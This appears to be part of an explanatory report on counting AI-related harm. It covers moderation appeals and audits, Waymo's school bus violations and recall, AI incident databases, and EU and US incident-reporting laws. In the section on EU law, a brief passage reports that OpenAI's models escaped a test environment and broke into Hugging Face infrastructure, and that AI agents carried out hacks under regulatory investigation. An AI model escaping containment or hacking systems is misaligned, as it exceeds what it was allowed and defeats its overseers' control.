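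The overturn rate can also fall when moderation hasn't improved. If a platform replaces a long form with a single button, more people with weak cases will appeal, and the rate will fall. It will also fall if the platform judges appeals badly. If reviewers recognize only half of the mistakes they see, every number of wrong removals in the table has to be doubled. An automated system that judges appeals against its own decisions will tend to repeat its mistakes, and a company could take the resulting low overturn rate as proof of accuracy. The Oversight Board warned against such automated appeals in its first ruling on a banned account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

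Appeals are more useful for finding a fault than for measuring how common faults are. When a Meta reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, the company may add it to a bank of images and automatically remove every copy. One mistake can then cause thousands or even millions of wrong removals, as the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* explains. In 2022 the board considered a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that Meta had wrongly added to such a bank. It urged Meta to recheck any image whose removal users often appealed successfully, and Meta has since built a system to detect spikes in wrong removals. A few hundred appeals can expose this kind of mistake, even if most affected users never complain.

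### Who appeals

People are more likely to appeal when they have more to lose. Camille Hanson, whose case Constantin describes, ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram, so she had good reason to fight her ban. Someone who loses a sarcastic comment usually won't appeal. Appeals therefore overrepresent mistakes that do serious harm, which helps a company find those mistakes but makes the overturn rate a poor summary of all its decisions.

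Serious cases can also be missing from appeals data. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that people can appeal "unless there are extreme safety concerns", so users facing the gravest accusations may have no right to appeal. More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board usable comments on its account case, and many complained of false accusations of child sexual exploitation. Some said they had been unable to appeal, and others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Users who hear such stories may not bother to appeal.

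Meta also gives some users a reason not to appeal. Since early 2025, people who break a less serious rule for the first time have been able to avoid a strike on their account by taking a short course. In three months, nearly 3 million people started the course, and more than 80% of them finished it. The board had recommended something like this, and it spares many users a penalty. But a user who broke no rule may also prefer a few minutes of instruction to an appeal they might lose, and then the mistake never appears in the appeal figures.

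Appeal rates also differ by region. The US and Canada produced 33% of the appeals to the Oversight Board in 2024 and Sub-Saharan Africa 3%, although Sub-Saharan Africa has about three times as many people. Differences in internet use explain some of this gap. Meta would have to compare appeals with removals in each region to find out whether users in Sub-Saharan Africa whose posts are wrongly removed are also less likely to appeal.

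In the EU, organizations can greatly affect which countries complaints come from. Belgium and Slovakia are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person at Appeals Centre Europe, but both have groups that file disputes in bulk, so their high rates may mean only that someone there is looking for decisions to dispute.

### Complaints about content left up

When a platform removes a post, it usually notifies the person who posted it, who has a clear reason to appeal. When it leaves up a threat or a racist insult, the person it harms may never see it. Strangers who see it may report it, but few will appeal if the platform rejects their report. In the second half of 2025, Tumblr's owner, Automattic, received 153 appeals from people who had reported content, according to its *Appeals by Reporters*. It classified 144 as invalid because they didn't challenge a decision on an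 earlier report. One of the other nine succeeded. Nine appeals are too few to estimate how much harmful content remains on Tumblr.

Organizations do much of this work instead. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the hate speech disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. The share was 84% for the Slovak group digiQ, and most of its cases involved posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed. Its results show a weakness in moderating Slovak that a global average would hide. But because these groups look for bad posts, much as hospital reviewers look for triggers, their success rate doesn't show how often platforms mishandle reports.

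Comparing the two kinds of dispute also helps show whether a platform removes too much or too little. For posts about restricted goods, such as drugs and firearms, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. Platforms seem to remove too many of these posts. For hate speech, it overturned 35 of 77 removals and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up, so platforms were making both kinds of mistake. Simply making a hate speech filter stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind and probably increase the other.

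Prevalence can miss the worst cases of this kind. In the Oversight Board's case about an account ban, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Neither picture could have visibly changed the prevalence of violent threats. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and it took two rounds of review to identify the threats. The board agreed with the ban but noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

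### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

To learn about the 980,000 removals that weren't appealed, a platform has to review a random sample of them again. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 and find 100 mistakes, or 5%. The platform can then estimate that about 49,000 of the unappealed removals were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40,000 to 59,000. Adding the 8,000 successful appeals gives about 57,000 mistakes, of which appeals would have found only one in seven.

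The result depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they wrongly classify 2% of the correct removals as mistakes, about 39 of their 100 findings will be false. They should judge each post without knowing whether anyone appealed, and a second person should check some of the cases, including ones the first reviewer considered correct.

Meta's precision figure comes from an audit of this kind, because its samples don't depend on appeals. It is good evidence that about a tenth of Meta's removals are wrong. But Meta labels the samples itself and publishes only one figure for each platform. The figure covers most enforcement actions, and Meta says it is still working to represent all parts of its platforms. The Oversight Board has recommended that Meta regularly publish the data it uses to check the accuracy of its rules on violence and incitement, so that outsiders can see whether mistakes in that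 area are isolated. Meta has not provided the data.

A global sample also contains very few of the cases that caused distress in 2025. If bans for child sexual exploitation make up one in 1,000 enforcement actions, a random sample of 10,000 actions will include about ten. Meta would need to sample those bans separately. Checking 1,000 of the 635,000 accounts it removed would let it estimate an error rate of around 5% to within about 1.5 percentage points. At 20 minutes per account, this would take about 330 hours.

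In December 2025, Meta promised to keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it isn't enforcing rules it has since dropped, but it didn't give an error rate. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish the number of accounts they disable under each rule that allows a ban after a single violation. That number would be the denominator for an error rate, and an audit could supply the number of mistakes.

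Even a careful audit will miss mistakes that don't show up in the record. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted the material, a reviewer who saw only the posts would classify the ban as correct, which would raise Meta's measured precision. Rodney could have explained what had happened. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she got her accounts back only after the New York Times intervened.

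## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, lets anyone download the list of crashes behind its safety figures, whereas Meta publishes a single accuracy figure for each of its platforms. Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers, and independent researchers have found results similar to the company's. But in the fall of 2025, its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, about three times every two weeks.

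### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. It bases this benchmark on police reports and official mileage estimates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people never report to the police.

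| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury in a collision at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

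The counts in the top two rows follow from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges account for chance in Waymo's own number of crashes but not for error in the benchmark. Without the benchmark's allowance for unreported crashes, for example, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. It has not driven enough miles to test whether it reduces deaths. The 95% reduction for serious injuries is based on three crashes. Waymo leaves a case out if it can't get the police report in time, and two missing cases would lower the reduction to 91%.

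Earlier comparisons had similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two peer-reviewed papers from Waymo's research program. One, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The other, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions at intersections. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

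The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and California has a similar rule, but neither rule requires them to report their mileage. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage.

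### Nineteen violations in Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped, since children may be crossing the road.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened a federal investigation on October 17, describes the car passing in front of the bus near children who were getting off, then driving along its entire left side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. The agency knew of no other case, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it considered "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents" to be high.

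The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin school district to review footage from cameras on its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, but the cameras had recorded 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to the station's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

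The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo on November 20. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*.

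The letter also complained that five of the violations had occurred after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software. These five violations do not necessarily show that the update failed, because some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo began installing the update on November 5 and finished on November 17, three days after the last of the 19 violations.

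### The recall

Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10 and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

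Waymo's engineers identified this fault in October while investigating an increase in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. So the company was tracking these events internally, even though they did not appear in its public safety data. It attributed 12 citations to the fault, all from September 25 or later. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations therefore had some other explanation, a warning that fixing this fault alone might not be enough.

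The cameras recorded another violation on December 1, after the repair, as Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports. By mid-January the district's total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Allowing for holidays, the five new violations took place over about six weeks of school. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have led to nine in that time, and at that rate chance alone would produce five or fewer about 12% of the time. The repair may have helped, but these numbers aren't enough to establish that it did.

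One of the later violations had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody was hit.

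### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has not disclosed the total number of incidents.

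Without the total and the dates, readers can't infer much from "most" about whether the cars improved. Suppose NHTSA found 100 incidents, 40 in the three months before Waymo completed the repair and 60 in the following year. Most would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate fell from about 13 to five. If Waymo also drove more miles per month after the repair, the rate per mile would have fallen even further.

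Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). If Austin's cameras were still running, this is good evidence of improvement there, because about 20 weeks of school at the previous winter's rate would have produced around 17 violations. But a car gets a citation only where a camera or a police officer catches it, so the claim covers fewer events than NHTSA's investigation does. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about every alleged incident it was aware of, including those in which a car passed while a stop arm was only starting to extend.

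### Why the crash rate did not change

A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has not crashed, so federal crash reporting rules did not require Waymo to report it. Such an event would not have been added to the injury figures either. The crash table would therefore have been the same if Austin had had 240 violations instead of 24.

Even if a car had hit and injured a child beside a bus, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen only from 183 to 184, and the reduction would have fallen from 82.1% to 82.0%. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit and injured a child near an elementary school, in an incident unrelated to the bus violations. Waymo told NHTSA the same day (NHTSA, 2026) and filed the required crash report five days later. The rules work well for reporting an injury to the regulator, but a regulator that waits for an injury learns about the bus violations too late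 to prevent it.

Miles are also a poor denominator for this fault. Most of Waymo's miles involve no school bus, and its cars drive at night, on weekends and during the summer. The risk falls on children at bus stops, mostly during a few hours on school days. The right denominator is the number of times a Waymo car encountered a stopped school bus. In Austin, 1.5 violations a week would mean that the cars failed once in 1,000 encounters if there were 1,500 encounters a week, but once in ten if there were 15. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each car. The public safety data do not include it.

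### Counting every event of one kind

Austin's cameras found the fault because they were meant to record every instance of one dangerous act. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes the procedure. When the software in a bus's camera detects a possible illegal pass, the camera automatically sends a clip to a contractor, BusPatrol. BusPatrol's staff discard clips that don't seem to show an offense. The school district's police decide which of the rest warrant a citation and mail it to the vehicle's registered owner.

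This is a full count of a narrow category. A random audit of 1% of Waymo's driving during those first three months would have had an 83% chance of missing all 19 violations. The cameras caught them without anyone reviewing the millions of miles in between. They also didn't depend on a witness deciding to complain, and the bus drivers, who were present every time, had told the district nothing.

The district could also separate Waymo's violations from everyone else's, because every citation listed the car's owner. A similar record of deaths among each doctor's patients could have exposed Harold Shipman. Such records help only if someone sorts them by name, and in Austin nobody seems to have done so until the news from Atlanta, weeks after the first violations.

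A full count suits events that are dangerous even when nobody gets hurt, easy to recognize from the record, and rare enough for people to check every one. In Austin, the law had already defined such an event, and the district had installed cameras to catch human drivers. An AI company counting a new kind of harm has to choose the category itself, and the count will miss dangers outside it, just as Austin's cameras would not have recorded a Waymo car that ignored a crossing guard.

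The count is also incomplete, because BusPatrol may discard some real violations and a district without cameras will report none. It leaves out the times Waymo's cars stopped correctly, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Waymo could produce a better count from its own sensors by logging every stopped school bus its cars encounter, what the car did, and which software version it was running. It could then calculate a failure rate for each software release and compare one release with the next within days.

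### Fewer injuries and a known fault

Waymo can reasonably argue that its cars make people safer overall. It estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and concludes that at least 841 people avoided an injury. Some were probably children, given the large reduction in pedestrian injuries. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, as five other vehicles did on January 12. When Waymo announced the recall, it cited its record on pedestrians but conceded that its cars' behavior "should be better", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

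Waymo's crash record is a good reason to keep its cars on the road, but it doesn't excuse their driving past stopped school buses. The cars' ability to avoid collisions at intersections doesn't depend on that behavior, so Waymo can fix it without losing the safety benefit. Waymo also has less excuse than a human driver for repeating a mistake, because it can update its whole fleet in under two weeks.

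What Waymo should have done while the fault remained is harder to judge. The hours when the district wanted the cars off the road make up about a quarter of a school week. Suppose Waymo drove 250,000 miles a week in Austin, a quarter of them during those hours. That weekly figure is plausible given its total of 21 million miles there by June 2026. Waymo's figures for Austin imply that if its passengers had made those trips with human drivers instead, there would have been about one more serious injury crash every two years. At 1.5 violations a week, keeping the cars off the road during those hours would have prevented more serious injuries than it caused only if more than about one in 140 violations would have seriously injured a child.

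Nobody knows whether the risk was that high. The cars' sensors were still working as the cars passed the buses, and could have made them brake for a child. No collision was reported in any of the 24 violations, but by the rule of three, 24 harmless events are compatible with a collision risk as high as one in eight per violation. Neither Waymo's good average nor the 19 videos therefore show whether refusing the district's demand was safer than accepting it.

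Koopman suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars, or used online bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. Safety drivers would have been expensive, but Waymo would have needed them only in Austin and only during bus hours. Passengers could have kept using the cars, and someone in each car could have seen whether a bus's lights were flashing. Koopman also doubts Waymo's claim that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses.

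## AI incident databases and reporting laws

Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on the news, so they contain the kinds of harm that journalists hear about and choose to cover. Federal regulators also learned from a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. New laws in the EU, California and New York make companies report some incidents directly to the authorities, but companies would rarely have to report a chatbot user's mental breakdown.

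### How the databases collect cases

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that groups articles and other reports about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

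AI incident databases overrepresent acute, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent chronic or diffuse harm, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian will probably be in the news the same day, but someone who spends three weeks in a delusion and then recovers usually won't be in the news at all.

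Even the cases that reach the databases are hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three covered many people at once, including one on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Largely because of two of these broad entries, the researchers' software put the total for 2025 at between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one person remained for 2024 and four for 2025. The recorded harm therefore grew fourfold, sixfold or more than five-thousandfold in a year, depending on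 what one counts.

Demand for conclusions from these databases is high. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian covered the post under a headline that called it a study. Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason to be careful about such statements.

### A test against mandatory crash reports

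Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based database against mandatory reports. Companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which listed 75 incidents involving automated vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. One of the researchers works for the nonprofit that runs the database, so the team had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

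The researchers borrowed an idea from public health agencies, which often describe an epidemic by its phase because they can't count every infection. Their six phases run from no known cases, through rare cases and rapid expansion, to a persistent problem that may or may not be under control. In the last phase, cases become rare again because safeguards work. They assigned each month a phase based on the level and trend of incidents, first using the database and then the DMV's reports.

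The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, since two people who label months at random will sometimes choose the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement, given how often each phase occurred in each source. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. It was 0.45 for the doctors who judged whether hospital deaths were avoidable.

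Sparse data explain part of this result. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the DMV's reports never produced the phase "no known cases", so the two sources could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, when chance would have produced about eight. That is a little better than kappa suggests, but still far too poor for a regulator to act on. (The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

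Delays in news coverage don't explain the mismatch. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation. The researchers also found five lasting changes in the number of incidents in the DMV's reports, only two of which also appeared in the database.

Abraham and colleagues then read the news reports themselves. They left out Teslas, which had human supervisors, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on how much the cars drive. They identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. They concluded that they had recovered two of the most important changes. The nearest changes in the DMV's reports came in December 2021 and August 2023, so the match is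 approximate.

This is weak evidence that experts can find what the statistics miss. The experts were the researchers themselves, who had also analyzed the DMV's reports. They acknowledge that they detected changes in how widely companies used the cars, not in how dangerous each car was. Their assumption about safety can also be wrong, as it was when a software release led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

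### Why a doubled count is ambiguous

The number of reports in a database is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harm reported

If the count doubles, any one of the three may have doubled. The count would also double if use quadrupled while the harm per use halved, which would mean the system had become safer.

Santoro calls this the denominator problem and considers driverless cars the one area of AI where it largely doesn't exist, because companies report miles driven as well as crashes. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of fake files, people who see them, or situations in which a fake could do harm, but nobody counts any of these.

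The number of California incidents in the database was roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024. Abraham and colleagues divided it by miles driven and found that the rate fell, which they interpreted as a sign that the incidents reflect growing use rather than worsening safety. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no improvement.

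### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, separately from the harm itself. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two consecutive periods, using direct measurements if possible, a combination of partial sources if not, and expert judgment as a last resort. If even experts can't narrow the range to within a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

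The classification depends on two trends, exposure and harm per exposure. A problem is "escalating" if both are rising and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising. Anything too uncertain is "unclassifiable".

Their main example is chatbot conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

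| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose by about two-thirds, but exposure tripled, so harm fell relative to exposure and the problem counts as "mitigating". After allowing for errors in the estimates, the researchers put the probability of "mitigating" at 59%, "unclassifiable" at 32% and "escalating" at 10%.

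The absolute numbers are probably much too high, because the researchers took the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations. They also applied OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, to both years and to every company's chatbots, so the estimated growth in exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The direction of the trend is more believable, because dividing one year's figure by the other's cancels any error that is the same in both years. But the error may differ between years, since the share of cases that reach the news can change quickly after a well-known lawsuit.

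The classification also averages over all US users, so it would still be "mitigating" if chatbots were getting safer for most people but more dangerous for teenagers who use companion apps. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analyzing teenagers and companion apps separately. For harms too private to reach the news, including those to teenagers using companion apps, they recommend surveys and data from the companies.

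### What the laws require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The company that provides such a system must report any serious incident, which includes any malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the company normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but 10 if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries. It can send an incomplete report first if it needs more time to investigate.

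Reports generally go to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. Under a 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 73 seems to have applied since August 2, 2026, but companies probably have nothing to report under it before December 2027. The Commission announced the August 2026 start in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.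 It didn't name Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, which Article 73 depends on. Most systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

Article 55 already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those classed as a "systemic risk" under the Act, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code commits them to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life.

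California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues summarize the reportable events as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the reporting deadlines as 15 days under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, and 72 hours under New York's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

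| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does one user's severe psychological harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authority or EU AI Office | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Yes, if a high-risk system caused it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Possibly |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours | No |

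### One user's breakdown under EU law

If a man in Ireland talked to a chatbot for weeks, came to believe that he must save the world, and ended up in a psychiatric hospital, the harm itself would qualify under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. The guidance counts any condition that requires hospitalization, and any psychological disease that keeps someone from important activities, including day-to-day functioning.

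The cause would be harder to establish. The chatbot must have been at least a likely cause, meaning that the man would probably not have become ill without its malfunction. The guidance also excludes harm from a user's "wrong, unexpected use", so a company could argue, as OpenAI has in court, that the user broke its terms of service.

An ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't apply to it. Article 73 could apply to exam-monitoring software that wrongly accused a student of cheating, if the student then became too depressed to leave the house. If a therapy app that counts as a medical device caused the same depression, the Act wouldn't require a report for that harm alone, because it requires reports about such devices only for violations of fundamental rights.

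Article 55 is the most likely route for the man in Ireland, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health. But the Commission's draft guidance doesn't cover Article 55, and the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Several security incidents in 2026 tested Article 55, but none concerned users' health. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI was required to report this incident but that the law may not cover future ones. According to Euractiv, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems,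 although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that by October the office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their AI agents, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached.

All these duties depend on the company knowing about the incident. If the man in Ireland never complains and nobody at the company reads his conversations, the 15 days never begin. Even a complaint may not be enough, because a support team like the one that answered Allan Brooks is unlikely to pass it to the company's lawyers.

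### Do real incidents lead to reports?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, excluding scams, misinformation and other deliberate misuse. They used software to search the reports for words that suggested monitoring, notification or a recall, and to compare the results with the requirements of the AI Act and two other frameworks. They found no sign of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered Article 73 of the AI Act relevant.

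The 82.9% figure reflects what journalists write more than what companies report, because a news article has no particular reason to mention that a company notified a regulator. It also doesn't show that companies broke the law, since nearly all of these incidents happened before Article 73 was in force, and many happened outside the EU.

Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected the rest. The 5% figure is probably too low, because faults that companies find and fix quietly rarely appear in the database, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that 87.5% of the incidents detected internally at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of those detected by outsiders. But their test for monitoring included how the incident was detected, so the definition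 itself accounts for some of this difference.

The US health department's inspector general tested whether hospitals met their reporting duties by starting from a random sample of patient records, which is a much better test than starting from the news. Regulators could test AI companies the same way if they had access to a random sample of users' records.

### How high the threshold should be

In its draft guidance, the Commission defends a high threshold on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that require no action. For chatbots, that stream could be very large. OpenAI's estimates imply that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 1% of them had to be reported, authorities would receive 5,600 reports a week about one product. Reading them at an hour each would take 140 full-time staff. Many of the users would have become ill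 for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

Reporting also puts users' privacy at risk, since each report could give a government details of somebody's mental illness. People who know this may stop confiding in a chatbot, including those it would have helped. A low reporting threshold may also make the most careful companies look the most dangerous, because a company that searches thoroughly for harm will have more to report.

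The main argument against high thresholds is that they apply to each event separately. A chatbot could push 1,000 people into a crisis one at a time without meeting SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties in a single incident. The EU's draft guidance has a similar gap because it requires reports of fundamental rights violations only if they affect people on a large scale. If VAERS had accepted only reports of mass injury, it would have excluded the first six clotting cases.

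A high threshold also leaves more to the company's judgment. The company has to decide whether the harm was severe enough to report and whether its product caused it, and it has a stake in both decisions. Hospital staff left many injuries unrecorded because they considered them known side effects, and a chatbot company could similarly leave a harm unreported because it decided the user was already ill.

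Laws that apply only to the most advanced models leave out much of the harm in the public record. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, analyzed cases in the AI Incident Database and found that the risk of harm was only weakly related to a model's capabilities. Many cases involved simple systems built for one purpose. Like any count from the news, CSET's evidence doesn't include how often people used each kind of system, but it does show that less capable systems can do serious harm.

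Workload is a good reason not to send regulators a full report on every suspected case, but not a reason to tell them nothing about cases below the threshold. Companies could report deaths and the most serious injuries individually and send regular totals for the rest, along with the number of users. The EU already has a similar rule for medical devices, whose manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in incidents that aren't serious individually. Totals would reveal much less about each user than individual reports, and regulators could use the number of users, which they now lack, to calculate how often cases are reported.

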